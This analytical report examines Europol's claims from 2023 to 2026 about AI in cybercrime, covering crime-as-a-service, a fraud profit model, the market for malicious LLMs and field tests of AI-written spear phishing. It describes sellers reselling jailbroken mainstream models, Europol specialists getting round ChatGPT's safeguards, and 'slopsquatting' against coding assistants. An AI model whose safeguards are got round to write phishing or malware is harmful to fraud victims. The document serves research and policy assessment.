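# Europol on AI and the economics of cybercrime, 2023 to 2026

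## How Europol assesses cybercrime, and how the cybercrime economy works

Europol, the police agency of the European Union, is based in The Hague and helps the police forces of the 27 member states fight organised crime, cybercrime and terrorism. National forces make the arrests, while Europol pools their intelligence, brings investigators from different countries together and lends them analysts and forensic specialists. For example, Europol coordinated the operation in which eleven countries shut down FluBot in May 2022, and ran a virtual command post for it, according to the agency's 2023 report *Cyber-attacks*. FluBot was a malicious program that spread between Android phones by text message. Europol handles cybercrime through its European Cybercrime Centre (EC3), which it set up in 2013.

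Since March 2023, Europol has claimed that artificial intelligence (AI) lowers the entry barrier to cybercrime, scales up fraud, and changes the market in which criminals sell services to one another. The entry barrier is the skill, money and contacts a person needs before committing a given crime. The claims mostly concern large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text and code and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. How credible the claims are depends on how Europol arrives at them and on how the cybercrime economy worked before these chatbots.

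### The publications

The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) is Europol's regular report on cybercrime affecting the EU. Europol calls it yearly but published no edition in 2022. The report is for people who set policy and policing priorities. Each edition describes the previous year, so the 2026 edition is about 2025 and can lag behind AI, which changes from month to month.

The Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (SOCTA) covers all organised crime in the EU, including cybercrime. Riehle (2025), in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, describes it as Europol's flagship report, published every four years. Europol compiles it from police data from across the EU, and it helps shape law enforcement policy (Insurance Journal, 2025).

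The report on ChatGPT that opened the series was a one-off study by the Innovation Lab, Europol's unit for new technology. It covered what criminals might do with that one product, about four months after its release, whereas an IOCTA reviews a year of investigations.

The Innovation Lab's report came out on 27 March 2023. IOCTA editions followed in July 2023 and July 2024, the SOCTA on 18 March 2025, and two further IOCTAs on 11 June 2025 and 28 April 2026. *IOCTA 2025* (Riehle, 2025), a notice in a legal digest, dates the 2025 edition to 11 July, which cannot be right because Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are turning stolen data into a thriving black market* (2025) covered it on 12 June.

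### What the method can and cannot show

Europol explains its method in an appendix to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), that year's IOCTA. The assessment draws mainly on criminal intelligence that member states and partner countries gave Europol from major investigations EC3 supported in 2025. EC3's specialists add their own judgement, and analysts supplement this with internal and external reports and open sources. The analysts use indicators covering criminal actors, their methods and infrastructure, their financial transactions and the effect on society. Europol describes the information as mainly qualitative. The 2025 edition used a similar mix of sources, including interviews with operational staff and input from EC3's advisory groups, according to the method note that Piracy Monitor's *Europol* reproduces.

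Evidence like this is good for establishing that a practice exists. In October 2025, for example, police from four countries arrested seven people who ran a farm of SIM boxes, devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards and send calls and texts in bulk. The farm had at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 active cards, and customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. The seizure shows that criminals rent out phone numbers on an industrial scale.

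The same evidence can't show how common a practice is, because investigations are not a random sample of crimes. Police open them where victims complain, where the damage is large, where foreign colleagues cooperate and where suspects leave traces. Europol acknowledges this in places. It calls the Philippines a hotspot for live-streamed child abuse, but adds that this probably has to do with the country's established cooperation and enforcement effort, while cases elsewhere go under-detected. On ransomware, it notes that closed gangs that build their own tools are less likely to turn up in seized or leaked data than gangs that buy from others. The same bias could well affect what police learn about AI. Buying a tool on a forum leaves a record with the seller, but a gang that runs a model on its own computers may leave none.

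Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. A brand is a name under which criminals attack. The number of brands can rise even if the number of criminals does not, because gangs change names and share members, and police break them up.

Case intelligence also cannot show what AI adds to criminal profits. That would require comparing, for example, the takings from the same fraud with and without AI, or from similar gangs before and after they adopted it. An investigation into one gang that used a chatbot does not provide such a comparison.

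### Europol's interest in the conclusions

Europol also uses the assessments to argue, fairly openly, for police powers and resources. In the foreword to the *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* (2024), Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, wrote that police would have to build up their staff and technical skills to counter AI-assisted crime. Riehle reports that the 2025 edition called for lawful access by design to encrypted channels. De Bolle presented the 2026 edition as a "call to action" and complained of restrictive rules on how long companies keep data. In that edition's introduction, Europol says that criminals adapt faster than police, and argues that police need their own AI and access to online services' data to close this "velocity gap".

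In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a new legal basis for Europol. It would require about EUR 1.053 billion in additional EU funding, according to the European Parliament's summary of the bill, *New Europol Regulation*. Agence Europe puts the resulting budget at almost EUR 3 billion for 2028 to 2034. According to Stanciuc's *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (2026), the plan would double Europol's staff and widen its data powers, and rights groups have warned of surveillance creep. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, objects in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that the agency would get unprecedented access to personal data.

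Europol therefore stands to gain if its own assessments are alarming. The counterargument is that investigators see evidence outsiders do not, such as seized servers, private chat logs and movements of money through criminal wallets. The Commission makes the related point in *New analysis on the EU's most threatening criminal networks* that no single national authority has the full picture of cross-border crime.

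Both points are fair, and they apply to different kinds of statement. Europol's access is very useful when it describes what police found on a server, and its interest is unlikely to distort such descriptions much, because other forces and eventually a court handle the same evidence. Access helps less when Europol judges that a threat is growing or will grow, and its interest could have more influence. Many of its judgements about AI are of this second kind.

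### Crime-as-a-service

Europol's claims about AI build on an older observation that cybercriminals rarely do everything themselves. They buy or rent tools, data and labour from other criminals, a trade known as crime-as-a-service. Criminals divide the work of a ransomware attack in this way. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Most gangs now also steal the data and threaten to publish it.

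The attack starts with access to a company's systems. Initial access brokers break in and sell that access to other criminals, sometimes advertising the company's revenue. They get some of the passwords they use from infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer, and others through social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up money, data or access. The most common form of social engineering is phishing, usually by a fake email or website. Brokers don't usually sell exclusive access, so several gangs may buy access to the same company. Europol notes that brokers specialise in particular technologies, which influences who becomes a victim, because gangs attack the companies their brokers can break into.

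Malware suppliers come next. One sells a dropper, a program that installs other malware on a machine. Another disguises the code so that antivirus software misses it, and a third tests the result against antivirus products before anyone uses it. The ransomware often comes from a ransomware-as-a-service group, which rents it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The group maintains the software and the site for leaking stolen data, and some groups also handle negotiations.

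Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2023* describes how criminals collect, divide and launder the money. Victims pay cryptocurrency into the group's wallet, and the funds usually pass through a mixer, a service that blends many people's coins to hide their origin. Software then splits the money between the administrators, the affiliate and the service providers. Some criminals launder their share themselves and others hire professionals.

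The criminals behind what Europol calls online fraud schemes buy from the same market. These schemes include investment fraud and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to trick a business into paying. A fraudster can buy a phishing kit, rent SIM boxes or pay for a service that fakes the caller's number. One such service, iSpoof, carried 10 million spoofed calls between June 2021 and July 2022, and investigators put the losses at more than EUR 115 million.

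Europol's reports contain a handful of prices for all this:

| Service | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| VPNLab, which hid users' location and traffic | from USD 60 a year | Europol, 2023 |
| Raccoon, an infostealer | USD 200 a month | Europol, 2023 |
| RedLine, an infostealer | EUR 140 a month, or EUR 740 for life | Europol, 2024 |
| LockBit 5.0, ransomware | a little over EUR 400 for access | Europol, 2026 |
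| Qilin, ransomware-as-a-service | affiliates keep 80 to 85% of each ransom | Europol, 2026 |

These examples are too scattered to form a price index, and some come from outside Europol, which cites the security company Trend Micro for LockBit 5.0. Still, they suggest that price did not keep many people out of cybercrime. Police arrested Raccoon's developer in 2022 and closed VPNLab in January of that year, months before ChatGPT was released.

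The technical barrier to cybercrime was also low before AI had any effect on it. By 2022 LockBit had automated so much of its platform that a low-level affiliate's only job was to get into the victim's network. Europol says phishing kits let criminal networks succeed whatever their level of expertise.

Skill and trust remained scarce despite low prices. Writing software that hides malware from antivirus programs takes rare skills, and closed groups work only with people they have known for years. Good affiliates are scarce enough that ransomware groups compete for them. In 2023 Europol put a beginner's share at around 20 to 40% of the ransom, and a proven affiliate's at up to 80%. Qilin offers some of the most generous terms on the market, which suggests that it values capable attackers more than fees. AI could plausibly replace some of this skill, but it is harder to see how it would replace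 the trust that closed groups require.

### A simple model of the fraudster's profit

Europol does not calculate what AI does to a criminal's income. A small model helps to keep its three claims apart. The model is an illustration and not Europol's, and the figures are invented. Take a fraudster who sends messages in bulk and talks to whoever answers:

profit = N·p·v − F − c·N − w·R

N is the number of messages sent, p is the share of recipients who pay, and v is the average amount taken per victim. F is the fixed cost of starting, such as a phishing kit and a fake website, and c is the cost of sending each message. R is the number of replies the fraudster must handle, and w is the labour cost of each reply.

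Suppose the fraudster sends 10,000 messages and 0.02% of recipients, or two people, pay EUR 500 each. The fraudster receives EUR 1,000. Starting costs are EUR 400, sending the messages costs EUR 300 (EUR 0.03 each), and handling 100 replies costs EUR 200 (EUR 2 each). The profit is EUR 100.

With everything else unchanged, halving the fixed cost to EUR 200 raises the profit to EUR 300, and so does cutting the labour cost to zero. If the share of recipients who pay doubles instead, to 0.04%, the profit rises to EUR 1,100, because there are two more victims at no extra cost. On these numbers, more convincing messages increase profit far more than cheaper tools do.

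The claim about entry barriers is mostly about the fixed cost, F, if F includes the time it takes to learn the trade. F determines how large a fraud must be to make a profit. In the example, each message brings in EUR 0.10 on average and costs EUR 0.05 in sending and labour, so the fraudster breaks even at 8,000 messages. Halving F reduces that to 4,000, so people who could never have run the larger operation can try the smaller one.

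The claim about how fraud scales concerns p, c and w. An LLM that writes fluent Danish or Greek may raise p, and automated sending lowers c. Labour is the hardest to scale, because a fraudster working alone can hold only so many conversations in a day. Agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps with little human involvement, would matter most here. If it could handle the replies, w would fall towards zero and the limit on R would largely disappear.

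The model overstates the fraudster's profit in some ways. It leaves out laundering fees and the risk of arrest, and it assumes that p doesn't change as others react. But banks and email providers improve their filters, and people who see more scams may grow warier, so an early gain in p could shrink as other criminals copy the method behind it. The model also fits mass fraud better than ransomware, where a gang may depend on a few large payments.

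Europol's claim about the service market concerns who supplies these inputs and at what price. A criminal might subscribe to a malicious LLM (a language model built, altered or marketed for criminal use without the usual safeguards), and the subscription becomes part of F. Or the criminal might get an ordinary chatbot to write the same messages for free. Fraud then gets cheaper and easier while sellers of criminal AI earn nothing, so the first two claims could be true even if the market for malicious LLMs stayed small.

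## 2023 and 2024: from a warning about ChatGPT to AI tools for sale

### The ChatGPT workshops

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next few months, Europol's Innovation Lab held workshops in which the agency's specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and other fields tested how criminals could abuse it and looked at how it might help investigators. Europol published the results in *ChatGPT* (2023) and gave a longer version only to law enforcement.

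The specialists worked with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which it said was less likely to answer harmful requests, and Europol checked the results again on the new model. Every type of misuse still worked, and some of GPT-4's answers were more advanced.

Silicon Republic's *Europol warns ChatGPT in the wrong hands can worsen crime* reports that Europol named three areas of concern: fraud and social engineering, disinformation, and cybercrime. Europol's argument about fraud is mostly that ChatGPT lets a criminal who knows only basic English write like a bank or a company director. Before, people could often recognise a phishing message by its bad spelling and grammar. The chatbot can also reply to messages in context and produce fake social media comments that make a fraudulent investment look popular. Europol concluded that criminals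 could create such frauds faster, more convincingly and on a much larger scale.

Disinformation has less to do with criminal income. The concern there was that ChatGPT could write propaganda quickly and in large amounts.

The specialists found that ChatGPT could produce basic malicious tools. Europol argued that this "provides a start for cybercrime" for someone without technical knowledge. It also argued that ChatGPT could lower the entry barrier to crime in general. The information ChatGPT gave the specialists was all freely available on the internet, but a beginner can learn faster from the chatbot than from a search engine because it answers follow-up questions and sets out specific steps.

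Europol acknowledged that ChatGPT had several limits. Most of its training data dated from before September 2021. Its answers were often basic, or plausible but wrong, and rewording a question slightly could change them. The malicious tools it wrote were simple. OpenAI's safeguards blocked openly harmful requests. The specialists got round them easily, but OpenAI had closed some of the loopholes by the time the study came out. Wrong answers are probably a bigger problem for beginners, who are less able than experts to spot them.

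The workshops tested what a model could do, not how criminals were using it. Police experts also asked the questions, and they know what to ask for and can tell a usable answer from a useless one. To measure the effect on the entry barrier, Europol would have had to give two groups of novices the same task, one with a chatbot and the other with only a search engine. The study says that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but it cites a December 2022 blog post in which researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated that this was possible.

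Europol expected criminals to combine chatbots with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's voices or faces. It also warned of "dark LLMs", chatbots without safeguards that criminals might host on the dark web (sites reachable only through anonymity software such as Tor). Europol said these could become "a key criminal business model of the future".

### The 2023 assessments barely mention AI

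The IOCTA 2023, published less than four months after this warning, does not mention AI. It says phishing kits let unskilled groups succeed, and the other aids to beginners it describes are also cheap and conventional. Programs for cracking passwords and testing stolen logins cost so little that criminals found it quite easy to take over accounts. RaidForums, a site with more than half a million users, sold stolen data in bulk, which suited less skilled criminals. Tutorials on fraud, phishing and malware also circulated on forums.

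Timing partly explains this, since the edition reviewed 2022 and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year. But the edition also discusses scams that exploited the February 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria, so the analysts included more recent events when they thought them important enough. The investigations that reached Europol most likely did not yet involve much AI.

Europol also published separate "spotlight" reports that year. The one on cyber-attacks does not mention AI either, and forecasts only that criminals are likely to "further embrace new technologies". It gives another example of unskilled people joining attacks without AI. Killnet, a pro-Russian group, encouraged low-skilled supporters to help overload websites with traffic, using services that anyone could rent online.

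Europol's spotlight report on online fraud, *Online Fraud Schemes*, followed on 19 December 2023, according to Riehle's *Report on Online Fraud Schemes* (2024). The Europol report's chapter on fraud against individuals, companies and public bodies presents AI as a way to impersonate people. The report describes one case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of EUR 35 million. The case comes from Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, so it did not involve ChatGPT. The chapter again attributes unskilled groups' success at phishing to phishing kits.

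### What Europol reported in 2024

The IOCTA 2024, which reviews 2023, lists AI among the main threats. Europol writes that cybercriminals increasingly use AI tools, which it calls "prominent commodities" on the market for criminal services. Sellers offer malicious LLMs on the ordinary web and the dark web, and some of these services help fraudsters write scripts and phishing emails.

The edition doesn't name any malicious LLMs or give their prices, sales or numbers of users, though it lists two subscription prices for the infostealer RedLine. The wording also varies between sections. In the list of key developments, AI tools "are" prominent commodities. In the introduction, malicious LLMs "are becoming" prominent, and in the outlook they "will become even more prominent". This makes it hard to tell how large Europol thought the market was in 2023.

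The edition does name OnlyFake, a service that sold AI-generated identity documents. Customers could use them to pass identity checks and open accounts at financial companies, which could make money laundering cheaper. Europol's source is a February 2024 article by the news site 404 Media, not an investigation. The article's headline puts "neural networks" in quotation marks, so the claim that the site used AI may have come from the seller.

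The edition describes deepfaked voices as a tool for CEO fraud and for "shock calls", in which a caller typically pretends that a relative is in serious trouble. It gives no case of deepfaked voices being used for either. It attributes a surge of thousands of shock calls a day across the EU to faked caller numbers, social engineering and call centres, so criminals seem to have reached that scale mostly by employing people.

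Europol's claim about ransomware matters most for the service market. It thinks that leaked source code and improving AI tools together "likely" speed up the development of new versions. It adds that AI tools without safeguards "might" reinforce the trend, since criminals can use them to assemble and debug code. The source code of the Conti, LockBit and HelloKitty ransomware families leaked in 2022 and 2023, and police suspect that some affiliates of ransomware services then built their own versions. Affiliates had good reason to do so, because police who seize a service's servers may find affiliates' personal details on them.

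An affiliate who manages without a ransomware service doesn't have to share the ransom, which would save at least a fifth of it on the terms Europol reported in 2023. AI could therefore take customers from one part of the service market while adding a new product to another. But the leaks alone may explain the new versions. In the headline of an August 2023 article cited by Europol, The Hacker News attributed hundreds of new variants to the leak of LockBit's builder, a program that generates the ransomware.

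The edition presents 12 police cases and operations in separate boxes, and only one of them involves AI. In Spain, a group of minors used an AI app to turn photographs of at least 22 girls into sexual images, which then spread on social media. The motive was bullying rather than profit. Europol notes that making such images does not take much technical expertise, so the case is still evidence of a lower entry barrier for one kind of crime.

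### What Europol forecast

The forecasts are in a closing chapter, under the heading "AI-assisted cybercrime has only just begun". Europol expected better deepfakes, more LLMs without safeguards and more AI-generated adverts for online fraud. It thought LLMs might let sex offenders groom children in any language. It also said criminals might use AI to improve their scripts for stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges.

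Europol describes the entry barriers to cybercrime as already falling, but uses the future tense for the effect of AI tools. In its list of key developments, it writes that the number of cybercriminals "continues to grow steadily", partly because "new technologies" lower the entry barriers. It does not name these technologies or say how many cybercriminals there are. In the fraud chapter, it writes that phishing kits reduce the expertise a fraudster needs. It predicts that AI tools "will lower the entry barrier to cybercrime" and that people with limited expertise "will be able to" carry out attacks and quite sophisticated frauds.

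The edition's only explicit statement about AI and the entry barrier to cybercrime in general is a forecast, made 16 months after the workshops had concluded that ChatGPT could already help beginners get started. Europol may also have meant "new technologies" to include AI, and a reader could easily take it that way.

### How large the market for malicious LLMs was

Researchers at Indiana University (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured this market in 2023, the year the IOCTA 2024 reviews. For their paper *Malla*, they searched nine underground forums and marketplaces using 145 keywords related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings posted between ChatGPT's release and October 2023, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious LLM. These listings offered 14 services from 11 sellers, and one seller had posted 11 of the listings.

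The market grew quickly. The first listing appeared on 12 April 2023, 16 days after Europol warned about dark LLMs, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August.

Lin and colleagues managed to obtain nine of the 14 services, seven of them by paying. Three other sellers took their money and delivered nothing, including those of WormGPT and FraudGPT. A fourth became suspicious and refused to sell. Forum users also reported scams involving four of the services. The table shows what happened to eight of the 14:

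| Service | Price | Model behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | EUR 109 a month | unknown | took payment but delivered nothing; later announced its closure |
| FraudGPT | EUR 90 a month | unknown | took payment but delivered nothing |
| BLACKHATGPT | USD 199 a month | unknown | took payment but delivered nothing |
| BadGPT | USD 120 a month | GPT-3.5 | website offline by March 2024 |
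| EscapeGPT | USD 64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | website offline by March 2024 |
| WolfGPT | USD 150 | Davinci-002 | stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | USD 10 | Davinci-003 | stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | USD 0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | stopped when OpenAI retired the model |

Most of the services that worked were resold mainstream models. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of them, four from the code or the hosting page and three with a classifier trained to recognise each model's output. Six ran on OpenAI's models, and the seventh on an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. Some sellers had added a jailbreak, an instruction that gets round a model's safeguards, while others used older models that had few safeguards. The sellers depended on OpenAI, and three services stopped working when it retired two old models in January 2024.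 By March 2024 only four of the nine were still available.

The services were cheap, but price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost USD 120 a month and did worse on almost every measure than Evil-GPT, which cost USD 10. Code from the best two services compiled about two-thirds of the time, while code from the worst one compiled 5% of the time. When the researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of software, the services produced 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked.

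Lin and colleagues also showed emails to 83 people and asked which were phishing. They recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by malicious LLMs and 69% of those from before GPT-3.5. Europol's argument about fluent language implies the opposite. However, 77% of the AI-written emails urgently asked for personal information, against 30% of the older ones, so the participants may have been reacting to the type of scam rather than the writing. Participants also saw the emails without sender addresses or links. All these results concern models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what criminals can get from today's models.

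Ten of the 25 listings had customer feedback, and four services kept receiving positive reviews. Three of those four were among the cheapest. However, reviews on criminal markets are not very trustworthy.

WormGPT is the only service whose income the researchers could trace. Its two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments totalling USD 28,325 between July and September 2023. For comparison, police believe the main administrator of iSpoof, the service for faking caller numbers, made more than EUR 2 million from it, though over a longer period. WormGPT did not deliver to the researchers, so some of its income may well have come from other customers who received nothing.

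Lin and colleagues argue that malicious LLMs undercut conventional malware on price, because even the most expensive one cost half as much as a worm on sale for USD 399. This comparison slightly overstates the LLMs' price advantage. The worm is a finished program, while the LLM subscription only buys help with writing one, and two months of it cost USD 398.

Free versions may have been more popular than paid ones. The researchers found 198 chatbots that would produce malicious content on Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where users can publish their own chatbots. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. But the researchers had used a filter for "not safe for work" content to find candidates, so many users may have wanted sexual material rather than help with a crime.

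"Prominent commodities" looks too strong a description of malicious LLMs in 2023, given these figures. They were on sale and their number was growing, but there were few of them, several were scams, and the traceable income was small. The study could still have missed a good deal, because it did not cover encrypted messaging apps, where Europol says criminals also advertise, or other AI products such as deepfakes and OnlyFake's documents.

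Counting products also doesn't show who uses them. AI lowers the entry barrier if it enables people to commit crimes they could not have committed before, but not if it only helps experienced criminals work faster. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an exploratory study of cybercrime forums, examines whether AI tools help new or existing users to learn. It searches forum posts for terms including "GPT", "Copilot" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write software from a description). This method finds criminals who talk about AI but is likely to miss those who use an ordinary chatbot without mentioning it, and Europol's 2026 edition reports that criminals often use public models.

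## 2025: AI as an accelerator of all organised crime

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (SOCTA), published in March 2025, was the first since ChatGPT's release. It presents AI as changing every kind of organised crime, from online fraud to drug trafficking.

### The changing "DNA" of organised crime

Europol argues that the "DNA" of organised crime, meaning criminals' tools, tactics and structures, is changing in three ways. Crime is becoming more destabilising, because criminals launder large profits through the legal economy, pay bribes, and increasingly work for hostile states. A ransomware gang can earn money from an attack on a government agency while the state that shelters it benefits from the disruption. Crime is also "nurtured online", because criminals recruit, advertise and take payment on the internet, and commit some frauds entirely there.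 Finally, AI and other new technologies, such as blockchain and quantum computing, accelerate crime.

AI accelerates organised crime partly by enabling more people to commit crimes. Europol writes that generative AI models have "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes", since criminals can now write in many languages, create malware and clone voices without technical skills. AI also makes existing operations more efficient by automating work such as phishing campaigns, so criminals can use fewer resources to choose victims more carefully and reach more of them in more countries.

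Eight months earlier, the IOCTA 2024 still used the future tense for AI's effect on the entry barrier to cybercrime. The SOCTA also drops the earlier "likely" from its claim about ransomware, stating that leaked source code and AI tools "have also accelerated" the development of new versions. Europol cites no new evidence for either change. Agence Europe's headline, *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*, went further, with a figure that does not appear in Europol's chapter on AI.

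### Cases and forecasts

The table sorts the SOCTA's main statements about AI by how Europol words them and what it offers in support.

| Statement | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI has lowered the entry barrier to digital crime | present fact | no case or figure |
| AI multiplies the amount of child sexual abuse images online | present fact | a police case with 25 arrests |
| Criminals use AI-written text in phishing and deepfakes in CEO fraud | present fact | no police case described |
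| AI can find software flaws, sort stolen data and negotiate ransoms | possibility | none |
| Online fraud will outpace other organised crime | forecast | current growth, without growth rates |
| AI could run entire criminal networks | possibility | none |

In the police case, a Danish man ran a website where he distributed abuse images he had made with AI. About 1,500 people had subscribed to its community. The case is good evidence that AI makes such material easy to produce, but it provides little information about profit, because users paid only a symbolic amount.

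The chapters on cyber-attacks and fraud describe two cases, with no mention of AI in either. One is the LockBit ransomware group, which police from ten countries disrupted in February 2024. The other is JuicyFields, an investment fraud that sold shares in cannabis plants from EUR 50. It had about 500,000 investors and reported losses of around EUR 645 million. The organisers built trust with real offices, staff and appearances at cannabis events, and they shut investors out in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

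Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing sector of organised crime and expects it to "outpace other types of serious and organised crime". It attributes this to AI's help with social engineering and to criminals' access to data. The forecast is plausible but would be hard to check, because Europol doesn't give a date or say whether it means the number of cases, the number of victims or the money taken.

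Europol discusses AI-run criminal networks in one sentence, which says that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks" but not which tasks the AI would take over or when. Even ordinary uses of AI are mostly still to come in smuggling, trafficking and other physical crimes, and Europol's conclusion describes them as "on the horizon". The claim that AI accelerates all organised crime is therefore much better supported for online crime than for the rest.

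Seven academics who advised Europol on the SOCTA praise it in a closing note but ask for more peer-reviewed research and "clear and consistent definitions" in the next edition.

### The comparison with 2021

Europol published the previous SOCTA on 12 April 2021, according to Riehle's *Europol’s SOCTA 2021* (2021). The outlook of Europol's *A Corrupting Influence* (2021) mentions AI only in the form of deepfakes, which "will probably become a serious challenge". The concern was mainly disinformation, and the source was a Forbes article.

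In 2021, Europol already thought cybercrime was becoming easier to enter because crime-as-a-service reduced the expertise people needed. It also expected more cybercriminals because young people with advanced technical skills might turn to crime if the pandemic left them without work. By 2025, the concern had shifted to people without such skills. Criminal services were still available, so a fall in the entry barrier since 2021 could be due to AI, better services or both, and neither SOCTA separates their effects.

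### Stolen data as the central commodity

Europol's IOCTA, *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), followed in June and covers the trade in stolen data and in access to computer systems. Criminals extort the owners of stolen data, use the data to prepare other crimes, and sell it. A single theft can serve all three purposes.

The trade works as a loop, which might run as follows:

1. An infostealer copies saved passwords and browser data from an office worker's computer. Its operator sells the data in bulk, usually unsorted.
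2. A buyer picks out a target and collects details such as the person's employer, location and interests, adding whatever the target has posted on social media.
3. An LLM turns these details into a message in the target's language that fits local customs.
4. The target enters a password on a fake website or opens a file that installs another infostealer. The infostealer can also take session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and copy the computer's settings so that the criminal's machine passes for the victim's.
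5. An access broker checks that the login works and sells it. Large companies in Europe and North America are in high demand.
6. A ransomware affiliate uses the login to break in and steals the company's files, which contain data on more people.

AI is most clearly involved in the third step. The other steps worked on a large scale without it, as police cases show. Microsoft found more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma, the biggest infostealer. LabHost rented out phishing kits for around USD 250 a month and had about 10,000 users when police disrupted it in 2024.

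AI could also help with the second step. Europol thinks some criminals probably specialise in extracting useful information from stolen files. An LLM that could do this cheaply might make it worthwhile to read data that criminals now sell unread. That could matter more than better writing, but the edition gives no example of it.

Europol also describes a new weakness that AI creates. Programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In "slopsquatting", a criminal publishes malware under an invented name that the assistants keep suggesting, so that programmers will install it. Europol cites a news article and a study of invented package names, but no investigation.

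### Whether AI has a smaller role than in 2024

In 2025 Europol gives AI less prominence as a commodity than it did in the 2024 edition, which called AI tools "prominent commodities". It now writes that "Data is the central commodity of the cybercrime economy". It lists malicious LLMs last among the subscriptions on sale, after phishing kits, infostealers, exploit kits, droppers and spoofing services. The endnote to that list cites the IOCTA 2024, so the list is not new evidence of a market for malicious LLMs.

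In January 2025, police closed Cracked and Nulled, two forums with more than nine million user accounts between them. Both offered AI-based tools that searched for security flaws. Cracked had made about USD 4 million and Nulled made about USD 1 million a year, but Europol doesn't say how much of this came from AI tools.

AI's role as a technique is at least as large as before. One of the five key findings is that LLMs and other generative AI "are improving the efficacy of social engineering techniques" by tailoring messages to victims and automating parts of the criminal process. The change of emphasis may also reflect the edition's subject, since a report about stolen data will naturally focus on data. Still, the wording of the two editions is consistent with a market in which criminals use AI widely and pay little for it.

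Europol supports the key finding with a report by the security company Trend Micro, one academic study and its own earlier publications. For deepfaked voices, it cites only its SOCTA and its 2023 report on online fraud. Of these sources, only the academic study measures how much AI helps.

### The study behind Europol's figure

Europol writes that phishing messages written by LLMs get far more clicks than "those likely written by humans", and an endnote gives the rates as about 54% and 12%. These figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person.

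Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them they would receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. In the control group, 12% clicked on an ordinary scam email. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

Europol's 12% is the rate for the control email. That email was based on spam that people probably wrote, so Europol's sentence is not strictly false, but it compares AI with poor human work. The human experts did exactly as well as the AI. CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* makes the same mistake, contrasting the AI's 54% with 12% for "human-crafted" attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues,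 2026), the journal version of the study, keeps all four rates and again labels the 12% as the control group.

The tie between the AI and the experts is imprecise because one person's click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points. The emails also differed, as the experts sent their whole group the same invitation to join a research project, while the AI searched the web for information about each participant and wrote an individual message. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

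In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails people designed using psychological techniques. AI seems to have caught up within a year, but the click rate for the experts' emails also fell between the two experiments, so the emails and participants must have mattered too.

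### A larger field test

The largest test of personalised AI phishing so far gave a less dramatic result. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software used models running on the researchers' own computers to search the web for each email address, summarise the results and write a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails from the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each.

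| Study | Email | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | ordinary scam email (control) | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | human experts, one email for the group | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | AI, personalised | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | AI, personalised, with human corrections | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | human, generic | 4.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues | AI, generic | 3.7% |
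| Czybik and colleagues | human, personalised | 24.2% |
| Czybik and colleagues | AI, personalised | 10.0% |

AI did not improve generic phishing in this test. Personalisation raised the click rate, and a person did it much better than the AI. The test used fairly small open models, so a criminal with a stronger model might well do better.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Only staff with public information online could receive personalised emails, while most generic emails went to staff without any. The researchers sent generic emails to about 600 staff with public information, and these staff clicked more often than those without it. Among staff with public information, the click rates were about 10% for personalised AI emails, 7% for the generic AI email and 5% for the generic human-written one.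 On these figures, personalisation raises the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, though the comparison groups are small.

More information did not make the emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the model reused less of the source material when it had more to work with, and these employees may also be more careful. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment, varies how much workplace information goes into AI-written messages. It starts from the related point that a wrong or unusual detail can expose the deception. It measures only whether participants, who knew the messages were simulated, say they would open a link.

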